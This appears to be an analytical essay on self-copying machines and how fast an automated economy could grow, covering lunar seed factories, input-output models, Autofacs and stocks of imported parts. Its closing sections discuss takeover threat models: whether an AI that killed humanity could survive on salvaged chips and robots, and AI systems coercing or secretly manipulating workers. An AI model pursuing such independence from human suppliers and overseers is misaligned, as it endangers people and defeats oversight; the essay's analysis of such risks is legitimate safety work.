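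The second generation of machines is worse than the first because the refinery can make only poor alloys. Metzger and colleagues assume that machines made of these alloys have to weigh 2.5 times as much. They compare this generation to the machines of the 1700s and expect later generations to resemble those of the 1800s and then the 1900s before returning to modern technology.

| Generation | New materials and products | Electronics | Control |
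|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | Arrive inside finished machines | People, remotely |
| 2 | The same, in larger amounts | Imported in complete boxes | People, remotely |
| 2.5 | Plastics, rubbers, some chemicals | Crude parts such as resistors made locally | People, remotely |
| 3 | More chemicals, simple fabrics | Circuit boards made locally, chips imported | People, with trials of autonomy |
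| 4 | Layered and other advanced materials | Machines for printing chips, built with imported chips | Mostly autonomous, closely supervised |
| 5 | Large-scale production | Chips made locally | Autonomous, loosely supervised |
| 6 | Everything the industry needs | Everything made locally | Almost fully autonomous |

Generation 2.5 has its odd number because its machines work alongside those of generation 2 instead of replacing them.

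Metzger and colleagues calculated two main cases, each with a new generation every two years. If the printers work at half their capacity, 12 tonnes landed from Earth grow to 156 tonnes of equipment with 60 humanoid robots. At full capacity, 41 tonnes grow to 40,000, with as many as 100,000 robots. Doubling the speed makes the final industry about 250 times as large, because the extra growth compounds. The faster case also requires more cargo from Earth, because a larger industry needs more electronics before it can make its own.

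These results depend on some generous assumptions. Each printer makes half a kilogram of parts an hour and has sunlight 70 percent of the time, so the first set makes

8 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 8,760 = about 24,500 kilograms of parts a year

At that rate, copying all 7.7 tonnes in the heavier alloys would take a little over nine months. But the commercial printers of the time printed only 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour, and at those speeds one generation could take ten years. Metzger and colleagues suggest casting many of the parts in moulds, which is much faster. Cutting the share of time in sunlight from 70 to 40 percent makes the final industry less than a tenth as large. If the robots take three times as long to assemble each machine, the cargo from Earth rises from 41 tonnes to about 83.

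The plan also assumes that the industry can reach full closure. Metzger and colleagues set targets for the share of electronics made on the Moon (90 percent in generation 3, then 95, 99 and 100) without deriving them from a list of parts and processes. They represent the production of all plastics and rubbers with one kind of chemical plant, which makes a kilogram an hour. The model therefore estimates how large a lunar industry would become if it reached full closure, but gives little evidence that it could.

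### Why plastics come before chips

Metals come first in this plan, and semiconductors are split between two generations. Solar cells, which need little processing, come in the first generation, and chips in the fifth. The machines that make chips are heavy and complicated, and copying them early would take up much of the industry's capacity. Chips are also light, so importing them is cheap while the industry is small. Before the industry can make chips, the third generation has to build 80 tonnes of construction equipment, ten times the weight of the first set, to put up dust-free laboratories.

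Plastics and rubbers come early because the next machines need gaskets, seals and insulators. The plant for solids lands with the first generation of machines, although the list of materials has no plastics until generation 2.5. It weighs about 760 kilograms, compared with about 1,040 for the metal refinery. The carbon would come from ice near the Moon's poles, which contains carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide. The 1980 NASA team counted only the tiny amount of carbon in ordinary lunar soil, which made plastics look much harder to produce.

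Only part of this order applies on Earth. By the paper's figures, just launching a 100-tonne seed into Earth orbit on its way to the Moon would cost $4 billion, or $40,000 a kilogram. A kilogram of plastic costs as much to launch as a kilogram of chips, which is a strong reason to make plastic on the Moon. On Earth, common plastics cost a dollar or two a kilogram delivered, so a small system could keep buying them for a long time. Chips still belong near the end, because they are light, easy to store and very hard to make.

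The order matters less for a country that automates its existing economy, because it already has most of the plants. Its growth depends on how quickly those plants can produce more plants.

### A small model of growth

Suppose that making a new machine, with all its materials, takes the work of one existing machine for one year. Call this a cost of 1.0 machine-years. If 10 percent of the machines wear out each year, the number of machines grows at a rate of

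1 ÷ cost − wear = 1 ÷ 1.0 − 0.10 = 0.90 a year

New machines start making others at once, so the growth compounds continuously. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, divided by the growth rate:

0.69 ÷ 0.90 = 0.77 years

Suppose that polymers account for 0.02 of the machine-year needed to build a machine. If they took ten times as much machine time to make, building a machine would take 0.98 + 0.20 = 1.18 machine-years. The table gives the result for this case and others. All the figures are illustrative.

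| Case | Cost (machine-years) | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.77 years |
| Polymers cost 10 times as much | 1.18 | 0.75 | 0.93 years |
| Polymers cost 100 times as much | 2.98 | 0.24 | 2.9 years |
| No polymers, and machines wear out twice as fast | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.85 years |
| Machines need polymers but can't get them | No new machines | −0.10 | Never |

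A tenfold rise in the cost of polymers adds only about two months to the doubling time. The cost would have to rise to about 450 times its original level to stop growth. Doing without polymers is better than paying ten times as much for them, as long as the machines still work at the same speed. But growth stops if the machines need a polymer part that they cannot make, import or replace, however small the part's share of the cost.

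The economists Jones and Tonetti have a similar model, in which every task is essential, so even infinite output of some tasks leaves total output finite. They call the tasks that limit total output "weak links".

### Binder's estimate for a whole economy

A real economy has many kinds of machines. To estimate how fast it could copy itself, Binder used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder.

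The latest detailed American tables are for 2017 and cover 402 industries. Plastics, synthetic rubber, tyres, refineries and semiconductors are all among them, so the estimate includes the materials that compact designs tend to leave out. Other tables record how much equipment and how many buildings each industry has and how fast they wear out. For every product,

output = inputs used up + replacement of worn-out equipment + new equipment

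Faster growth requires more new equipment, which limits how fast all the industries can grow together. John von Neumann, who also devised the self-copying machine, worked out how to calculate this maximum rate.

Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's technical series, uses the 398 industries whose products the tables track in matching detail. It adds two more, one that makes $30,000 robots and one that runs data centres. The table below is for plants that run around the clock except for maintenance. Each row's conditions also apply to the rows below it.

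| Conditions | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers replace labour at a cost | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fuel extraction need twice as much equipment | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| New equipment takes a month to start work, and buildings six | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

With plants running only their current hours, the first four rates are between 0.45 and 0.61. The same calculation with free labour gives 0.39 for Germany and 0.68 for France, so the result isn't peculiar to American industry.

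In an economy growing this fast, machinery would rise from 1.1 to 17 percent of output and basic metals from 0.6 to 6.7 percent, while robots would make up only 1.4 percent. Binder's table shows that making robots and chips ten times as expensive would cut the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 per year and lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years. That is still fast, but reliable robots and cheap computing matter more than Binder suggests in his essay, where he writes that the higher costs wouldn't slow growth significantly.

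In his calculation, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.58 if oil and gas extraction needed five times as much equipment. The same change in copper, nickel, lead and zinc mining would lower it only to 0.78.

### What the tables can't show

Binder assumes that AI and robots can already do every job in every industry, including the repairs that are now hardest for robots. Binder also assumes that research has finished and that the economy neither imports nor exports. The model in effect treats imports such as EUV scanners and photoresist as if American industry could make them as easily as the machinery and chemicals it already makes.

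The tables also use averages. An industry that makes thousands of chemicals appears as a single row in dollars, so a missing resist solvent would hardly change the totals, even if it stopped every chip plant. The equipment data are coarser still, covering only about 70 broad groups, and the model gives each of the 398 industries its group's figure. Plastic resin and medicine makers, for example, are both in the chemicals group, so the model assigns them the same amount of equipment per dollar of output. Because equipment sets the growth rate, the estimate is little help in judging whether plastics are harder to expand than other chemicals.

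One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought advanced chips would hold back growth, because chipmaking is complex and its equipment takes a long time to arrive. Binder replied that semiconductors are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that such an economy could make up for long delays by building more plants. But he said he hadn't investigated this in detail, and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry. His argument works if chip plants are merely expensive or slow to build, but not if the machines lack the know-how to run them.

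Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, accepts that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible, but thinks they provide very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables describe industries that people already run successfully. They show how fast a system could grow, assuming it is already complete.

The estimate may be too low in another respect, because it assumes today's production methods. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* removes the offices and services that exist only for human workers, and uses cheaper machines that wear out sooner. An economy that doubles every year grows a billionfold in 30 years, so there is little point in building a machine to last that long.

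Binder also looked at American tables going back to 1947, when the possible growth rate was more than twice as high as in 2017 because factories used more workers and less machinery per unit of output. Once robots make labour cheap, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers could be a better choice than a modern one with five. These changes together give doubling times of four to eight months. They also support Metzger's use of crude machines, but only if robots become much cheaper to use than workers. Only 97 of the 398 industries were similar enough across the years to compare, and robots and chips still had to come from the 2017 economy.

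Carl Feynman commented that an economy could double much faster if everything in it were smaller, as in the Autofac. He proposed growing a miniature economy first, then using a small part of it to make full-size goods. But the Autofac's five-week figure excludes making the castings and electronics, while Binder's one-year figure includes making everything from ore and oil.

### Which industries grow first

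Today's economy has too many shops and houses and too few machine tools for rapid growth. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the fastest way to change this mix without lowering anyone's standard of living. In that calculation, machinery and basic metals double within months, because the United States now makes little of either. Construction takes longer, and energy is the slowest of the essential industries, because it is already large and power plants need a lot of equipment.

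If plants run around the clock, half of all output is invested and new equipment takes six months to start working, energy output doubles in 4.3 years. The next doubling takes 2.3 years, because by then the economy has the right mix. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year, which Binder considers broadly in line with Epoch AI's estimates of what suppliers could support.

The amount invested makes surprisingly little difference to how soon output doubles. In a simpler version of the model, investors put part of the economy's output into a separate automated sector. If they invest 13 percent of GDP each year, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1 percent, it takes about twelve. Investing 130 times less delays the doubling by only about seven years because the automated sector needs just a few more doublings of its own to make up for the smaller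 start.

### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Binder assumes full automation from the start. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, also covers the period before robots can replace people.

| Stage | What does the physical work | Estimated growth |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People, following instructions from AI | A single rise of about tenfold |
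| Autonomous robot factories | Robots and other automated machines | Doubling about once a year at first |
| Nanotechnology | Very small machines that copy themselves | Eventually doubling in days or weeks |

In the first stage, workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI systems tell them how to do each job. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could make workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive. Office workers who move to manual jobs could double the manual workforce. Multiplying the three gives a 12-fold increase in output, which they round to tenfold. The forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* predicts this increase within a few years. The figure for firms comes from comparing the best with the average. Some of that gap may reflect better locations or higher prices. Binder assumes this is true of factories, so he counts only a third of the gap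 between them.

For robot factories, Davidson and Hadshar compare what American manufacturing produces with the equipment it uses. In 2022 it added $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note prints "bn" for both). At that rate, it would take about two years to produce equipment worth as much as its own. In the small model above, if building a machine takes 5.4 ÷ 2.6 = 2.08 machine-years and 10 percent of machines wear out each year, growth is 0.38 a year and the doubling time is 1.8 years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could make this two to four times faster, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

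Their other method starts from the price of a humanoid robot. If a robot costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, it pays for itself in five months. But that price is for a robot from an existing factory, whose cost is spread over many years. Allowing for new factories raises the estimate to one or two years, and cheaper planning and design by AI brings it back to about one. The note's final figure is "on the order of a year" in the main text but "a few years" in the appendix. For comparison, the world's stock of robots last took six years to double.

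The third stage relies on learning from experience. In many industries, costs halve after production has doubled between one and ten times. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, and the first three took a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that three months each. The total would never reach six years, however many doublings followed. No physical process can continue like this, so Davidson and Hadshar look to living things for an upper limit on the growth rate. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks.

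Those animals are weak evidence for machines that make their own materials. A fruit fly eats sugars and proteins that other organisms have already made, much as the robot that plugs in a fuse starts with almost all the work already done. Davidson and Hadshar also warn that one kind of factory or machine could hold back all the others if its cost falls more slowly than theirs. Chip plants could be an example.

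### Construction, permits and energy

Construction slows growth because materials do no useful work while they sit in a half-finished plant. If every new machine in the small model starts work after a delay of *τ* years, its growth rate *g* becomes

*g* = e^(−*gτ*) ÷ cost − wear

With the starting figures, a delay of six months lowers growth from 0.90 to 0.63 per year and raises the doubling time from 0.77 to 1.1 years. A delay of two years lowers growth to 0.37 per year, but the industry still doubles in 1.9 years. Construction therefore limits growth, and better machines can't do much to change that. The average delay is only about half the construction time, though, because builders install much of the equipment near the end.

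Permits are harder to put into such a model. Forethought claims, in its introduction to an interview with Binder, that roughly annual doubling holds "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". But the fastest cases in Part 3 assume that AI removes all regulatory delay. Waiting for permits matters less than it seems, because a company can apply before it buys any steel. If permits take two years and the industry doubles every year, the company must apply for four times as many plants as it is building at the time.

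Refusals to allow construction matter more. PBS's *Why communities are revolting against data centers* reports opposition to data centres from both political parties across the United States, partly over water and energy. An industry that doubled every year would need new sites for mines, power lines and chemical plants much faster than data centres do now. Binder argues that if one state or country refused, another would accept and grow rich. That makes a permanent worldwide ban unlikely, but a permissive country would still need the right ores, ports and suppliers.

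Energy could slow growth even if every permit were granted. At the costs expected for 2030, Part 1 gives a solar-powered economy a growth rate of 0.45 instead of 0.79, but this includes only four hours of battery storage. A reader objected that four hours is not nearly enough for reliable power, and Binder agreed. More batteries would slow growth further, unless factories that can pause, such as hydrogen plants, ran only when the sun shone.

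The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects more generally that steady exponential growth requires twice as many machines to produce twice as much. If they produce even slightly less, growth eventually fades. In this view, the forecast of Davidson and others follows from an exact proportion between machines and output that real economies are unlikely to have.

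How soon growth slows depends on how strongly returns diminish. If output in the small model rises with the number of machines to the power of 0.95, growth falls from 0.90 to 0.61 a year by the tenth doubling, when there are about a thousand times as many machines. With a power of 0.8, growth falls to 0.15 a year, and the next doubling takes more than four years. Poorer ores, longer transport routes and crowded sites push the power below one, while larger plants and better designs raise it. Binder's estimates for metals suggest that returns diminish only weakly over the first few doublings, but nobody has measured this for an economy that builds its own workers.

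## How long the machines could last without human suppliers

All of these growth rates assume that materials keep arriving. If human suppliers stopped delivering, the machines would be in one of three conditions.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Growing without imports | The machines make everything that each additional machine contains or uses up |
| Holding steady without imports | They make or salvage enough to replace the machines that wear out |
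| Running down | They use stocks and salvage, and their number slowly falls |

A system can maintain its size without being able to grow. For example, it might recover all the neodymium from worn-out motors but have no mine to supply neodymium for additional motors.

### How much the machines would import

Suppose each copy needs *v* kilograms of imported vitamins. Growing from *N*₀ machines to *N* takes

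*v* × (*N* − *N*₀) kilograms in total

If each machine lasts *L* years, keeping the number at *N* takes

*v* × *N* ÷ *L* kilograms a year

The growth formula leaves out replacements for machines that wear out. Replacements add little when growth is fast, because most of the machines are new.

*It's time for a self-reproducing machine* describes Carl Feynman's plan for Baffin Island, a constantly windy Arctic island bigger than California, with 15,000 inhabitants and an iron mine. Feynman would put a single Autofac there and supply it with electricity, steel and other parts. After a year there would be a thousand Autofacs, which would start building wind generators and a steel mill. From then on, people would supply only the starter packs, which weigh about a kilogram each. Two years later there would be a billion Autofacs. These dates fit his five-week copying time, because 30 doublings take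 150 weeks and 2³⁰ is just over a billion.

In the first year, 999 copies at 60 kilograms each would take about 60 tonnes of imports. The next two years would take

1 kg × (1,000,000,000 − 1,000) = about 1 million tonnes

Each copy would need to import only a sixtieth as much, but total imports would be nearly 17,000 times as large. The last doubling, which takes five weeks, would require half of the million tonnes of imports.

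Sea ice makes that harder because it stops most ships for much of the year. If none could land for nine months, the Autofacs would double in number 7.8 times before the next delivery. Each Autofac on the island when the ice closed in would need about 222 kilograms of starter packs in store (2⁷·⁸ − 1), more than four times its own weight.

A kilogram per copy is also too little. Adding Feynman's 3.6 kilograms of lubricant and cutting fluid per copy, and 0.6 kilograms of lining for the steel mill's furnaces, raises the total to about 5.2 million tonnes. Feynman suggests that the finished population might make lubricant from carbon dioxide in the air, but this would come too late to supply the machines while their population is growing.

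Keeping a billion Autofacs running could take even more. Feynman expects each one to make at least seven copies before it wears out. Seven copies take 35 weeks, or 0.67 years, so the starter packs alone would come to

1 kg × 1,000,000,000 ÷ 0.67 = about 1.5 million tonnes a year

which is more than the whole two years of growth took. Seven copies is his minimum, and Autofacs that lasted ten years would need only 100,000 tonnes a year. But a longer life wouldn't reduce the need for oil. At the rate estimated earlier from the European milling centre, each Autofac would use about 4.3 kilograms of fluid a year, or 4.3 million tonnes for all of them, unless they recycled it.

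The island might not have enough wind for a billion Autofacs. Feynman counts 400,000 square kilometres of usable land and says the spacing of the wind generators is the limit. At 3 kilowatts each, a billion Autofacs would need 7.5 watts per square metre of that land. Large wind farms average about 2 watts per square metre or less, which would be enough for roughly 270 million Autofacs at most.

### How far a stock goes

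Machines could prepare for a loss of suppliers by storing vitamins. Suppose the stock is *K* times what the first generation of copies needs. After *d* doublings, the machines have used 2*ᵈ* − 1 times that amount, so the stock runs out when

*d* = log₂(*K* + 1)

A stock a thousand times the first generation's need allows about ten doublings (*d* = 9.97), which would take the Autofacs 50 weeks. A stock a million times that need allows 20 doublings, and one a billion times that need allows 30.

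The same stock lasts far longer if the machines stop multiplying. A thousand starter packs could replace a single Autofac a thousand times, enough to last over 670 years if nothing in the packs spoiled. The table shows what happens if one Autofac starts with a thousand packs, multiplies for a while and then uses the rest only for replacements.

| Doublings before stopping | Autofacs | Packs left | Time the remaining packs last |
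|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 993 | 84 years |
| 5 | 32 | 969 | 20 years |
| 8 | 256 | 745 | 2 years |
| 9 | 512 | 489 | 33 weeks |
| Nearly 10 | 1,001 | 0 | No time |

In the last case, every Autofac would wear out within 35 weeks of using up the packs. A system likely to lose its suppliers would therefore last longer if it stopped growing early, while it still had most of its stock.

Salvage can stretch a stock. If the machines recover a share *s* of the vitamins from each worn-out machine, holding steady takes only (1 − *s*) times as many imports. With no imports and no stock left, the number of machines after *t* years is

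*N* × *s*^(*t*/*L*)

If the Autofacs recovered 90 percent of their vitamins, their number would halve in about 4.4 years. If they recovered 99 percent, it would take 46 years. But a new machine needs every vitamin, so the one with the lowest recovery rate determines how fast the population shrinks. A population that recovered 99 percent of its chips but only half of its seals would halve every 35 weeks, unless it had a stock of seals.

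### Which materials keep

Rubber gets harder, softer or more brittle as it ages, even on a shelf. ISO's *Rubber products*, an international storage guideline, groups types of rubber by how easily they deteriorate. AVMR's *How Long can Rubber Products be stored for?*, a guide from a supplier of rubber parts, gives an initial storage period and an extension. Someone inspects the parts when the initial period ends, and if they look unchanged, they can stay in storage for the extension.

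| Type of rubber | Initial period | Extra period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural rubber, butadiene-styrene rubber, polyurethane | 5 years | 2 years | 7 years |
| Butyl, neoprene, nitrile | 7 years | 3 years | 10 years |
| EPDM (common in weather seals), silicone, fluorocarbon | 10 years | 5 years | 15 years |

These limits are cautious and apply to finished parts stored in good conditions. A seal can outlast its limit, so machines that could test each part might safely use older ones.

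Oil keeps for a shorter time because it reacts slowly with oxygen, even in a closed drum, and some additives settle to the bottom. Manufacturers usually advise using sealed oil within one to five years, and many cutting fluids that contain water within about a year. Cold storage helps because the speed of the reaction with oxygen roughly halves for every 10°C drop in temperature. By that rule, an oil that kept for five years at 20°C would keep for 20 years at 0°C. Baffin Island would be a good place to store oil, though freezing can ruin fluids that contain water.

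Chips wear mainly while they run, as heat and current slowly damage them. In storage, the main danger is moisture, which corrodes the metal contacts. Chips in sealed, dry packaging often still work after ten years or more. Some parts around them are less durable. Flash memory, which often holds a machine's control program, can lose its contents after a decade or two, so the machines would have to rewrite it periodically. The liquid in some capacitors (parts that store charge and smooth the power supply) dries out or breaks down.

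Chips also take up little space. Over 20 years, a thousand Autofacs that each last 35 weeks would need about 30 sets of motor controllers containing 60 kilograms of silicon. Even if the finished chips weighed ten times as much, they would fit in a small van. Without recycling, the same Autofacs would use 86 tonnes of fluid in that time. Chips are the hardest of these materials to make and the easiest to store, so a system could import enough of them to last for years and work on making oil and rubber first.

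Storage life matters more the slower the machines multiply. Autofacs that doubled every five weeks would use up a stock for thousandfold growth in less than a year, before any of the rubber reached its storage limit. An economy that doubled once a year would take ten years to use the same stock. It would use half of it in the last year, when natural rubber parts would be at least two years past their limit. Freitas and Merkle quote an early proposal for "artificial living plants", machines that would pass a billion in 30 years if they doubled once a year. A stock for all 30 doublings would have to last twice as long in storage as the most durable rubber in the table.

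A population of constant size has the same problem. If its machines last 35 weeks, it can use only about ten sets of natural rubber seals before the rest are seven years old. Storing more would be wasteful, even if it had the space.

### Whether an AI system could survive on salvage

Some writers on AI risk fear that a very capable AI system could kill everyone on Earth without warning. *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, an essay from AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, argues that such a system would then lose the workers it depends on ("TAI" stands for transformative AI). People run the power stations and make their spare parts. The GPUs that do most AI computing last about 5 to 7 years, by the essay's figure. Making new ones takes specialised companies in several parts of the world, whose unwritten know-how other organisations have found hard to copy.

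According to the essay, an AI system might work out how to do all this itself, but it would be risking its own survival unless it tested every step beforehand. People would also notice an AI system making chips or running a power grid much more easily than they would notice it hiding its aims. It could instead persuade or force people with the right skills to help, but they are numerous and scattered around the world. The argument depends on the system having long-term goals and needing to survive to pursue them. By the essay's reasoning, a system without such goals would also have less reason to seize resources and kill people.

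Several readers questioned whether the system would be so unprepared. One replied that any AI system able to kill everyone at once would probably have secured its supplies first. Another expected the cheapest route to independence to involve keeping some people at work, possibly for generations. A third, commenting on the AI Impacts website, agreed that an AI system would need people for some time but thought the essay overlooked obvious ways to shorten that time. That reader suggested considering what someone with the influence of a finance chief at a medium-sized company could do in advance to help an AI system keep running without people.

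Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks salvage would be enough even with very little preparation. He imagines one AI system about as capable as John von Neumann, running on a single chip with a solar panel and controlling two robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from empty houses and data centres, and each chip runs another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from scavenged parts and repair one another. Byrnes points out that solar panels can work for 30 years, and students have spent about $20,000 to build crude robots that can cook and vacuum under remote control. The AIs would have decades to develop a simpler way to make chips, such as writing them with huge numbers of slow electron-beam machines.

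A critic answered that these machines would fail first. The critic expected electricity grids to collapse within days and generators to break down within weeks or months, leaving no power to build anything. Byrnes replied that his solar panels didn't need a grid. Many home systems switch off when the grid fails, but he thought a good engineer could get round this with car batteries and spare wiring. The critic then agreed that an AI system with its own power supply could rebuild, though slowly and with difficulty.

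The power supply would have to be larger than Byrnes's description suggests. A data-centre GPU can draw 700 watts. A 400-watt panel at a sunny site produces about 80 watts on average, so running one GPU day and night would take nine panels, which would still fit on one roof. The batteries and the electronics that convert the panels' current usually wear out well before the panels do, so the robots would need to replace or repair those too.

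Other critics doubt the robots more than the power supply. They expect that each robot made from scrap would be less precise than its maker, and that the work would wear out the original robots. A simple model helps to show how much this matters. Suppose that each robot builds *r* others on average before it fails for good, with building and failure happening at random. If *r* is 1 or less, the robots always die out in the end. If it is higher, the chance that a group of *n* robots dies out is

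(1/*r*)*ⁿ*

With *r* = 2, two robots have a 25 percent chance of dying out, while ten have only a 0.1 percent chance. Starting with more robots therefore protects against bad luck, but it doesn't stop poor workmanship from lowering *r*. If *r* started at 2 and fell by a fifth with each generation, it would drop below 1 in the fifth generation. The robots would then need the toolmakers' methods for restoring accuracy, as well as scrap.

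Today's robots are probably well below that threshold, since they struggle to pick up towels and batteries reliably. AI Impacts has the better argument about present robots. Byrnes's scenario depends on an AI system that controls crude robots much more skilfully than current AI systems do.

How long the machines could last also depends on how much computing each robot needs and how long the chips last. The essay's figure of 5 to 7 years is for chips in use, and companies often replace working chips because newer ones are better. Some of the essay's critics think most chips would work for decades, especially if robots kept them clean, cool and idle until needed. The table shows how many chips would still work after 60 years if robots salvaged 100 million.

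| | Half fail every 6 years | Half fail every 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips left | 98,000 | 25 million |
| Robots, at one chip each | 98,000 | 25 million |
| Robots, at 10,000 chips each | 10 | 2,500 |

If half of the chips fail every six years, the shorter chip life, the machines still have a useful workforce after 60 years, provided one chip can run a robot. If each robot needs 10,000 chips, only ten robots remain, far too few to rebuild a chip industry. The number of chips a robot needs is unknown, so counting chips can't yet settle the dispute.

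### What suppliers could demand, and for how long

People who supply vitamins could influence whoever controls the machines, including an AI system, by threatening to stop. A cutoff would affect growth first, because the existing Autofacs would keep working until they wore out. Even if the Autofacs had stored as many starter packs as they had ever used, the stock would last for only one more doubling, or five weeks.

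Suppliers of services have more immediate power than suppliers of materials, because services can't be stored. If the owners of the Autofacs' distant data centre cut the connection, work on the island would soon stop, even with years of starter packs in the warehouse. Autofacs with their own computers would avoid this, but those computers would add to the imports.

A supplier's power also depends on how many competitors it has. ASML alone could stop a system from adding advanced chip plants, because it is the only maker of EUV scanners. A lubricant company has much less power, because the machines could buy from a competitor. Substitutes also limit a supplier's power. If the machines could make do with silicone seals, a rubber supplier could at most force them to accept extra leaks and repairs.

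A supplier's power shrinks as the machines start making the vitamin themselves. If they can make *p* kilograms a year, they can sustain

*p* × *L* ÷ *v* machines

without imports. A plant that made 1,000 tonnes of starter packs a year could sustain about 670,000 Autofacs. Suppliers could then still prevent the Autofacs from reaching a billion, but they could no longer shut the whole system down. They would lose their remaining power over growth once the machines could also copy the plant and everything that feeds it.

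Suppliers might become unable to use their power long before that. Feynman estimates that a billion Autofacs would amount to about a third of the Earth's industrial capacity. If people depended on the goods by then, cutting off the starter packs would hurt them too. The suppliers would also have to act together, since any one of them could profit by selling while the others refused.

Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and stay in control while they still needed people for important physical tasks. They might get people to do this work by manipulating or coercing them, perhaps in secret. When Cotra and Lee discussed AI directing workers through earpieces, Lee hoped people wouldn't put up with it. The AI systems' dependence on human workers gives those workers power only if they know they are needed and can refuse.

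It may also be hard to tell when the machines have stopped needing people. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody knows whether the few remaining people are replaceable. AI Impacts notes that asking an AI system to prove it can rebuild itself would be obviously dangerous. Stopping deliveries would be another test, but large stocks would delay the result. Machines with ten years of chips in store might run normally for most of that time, whether or not they could make new ones.
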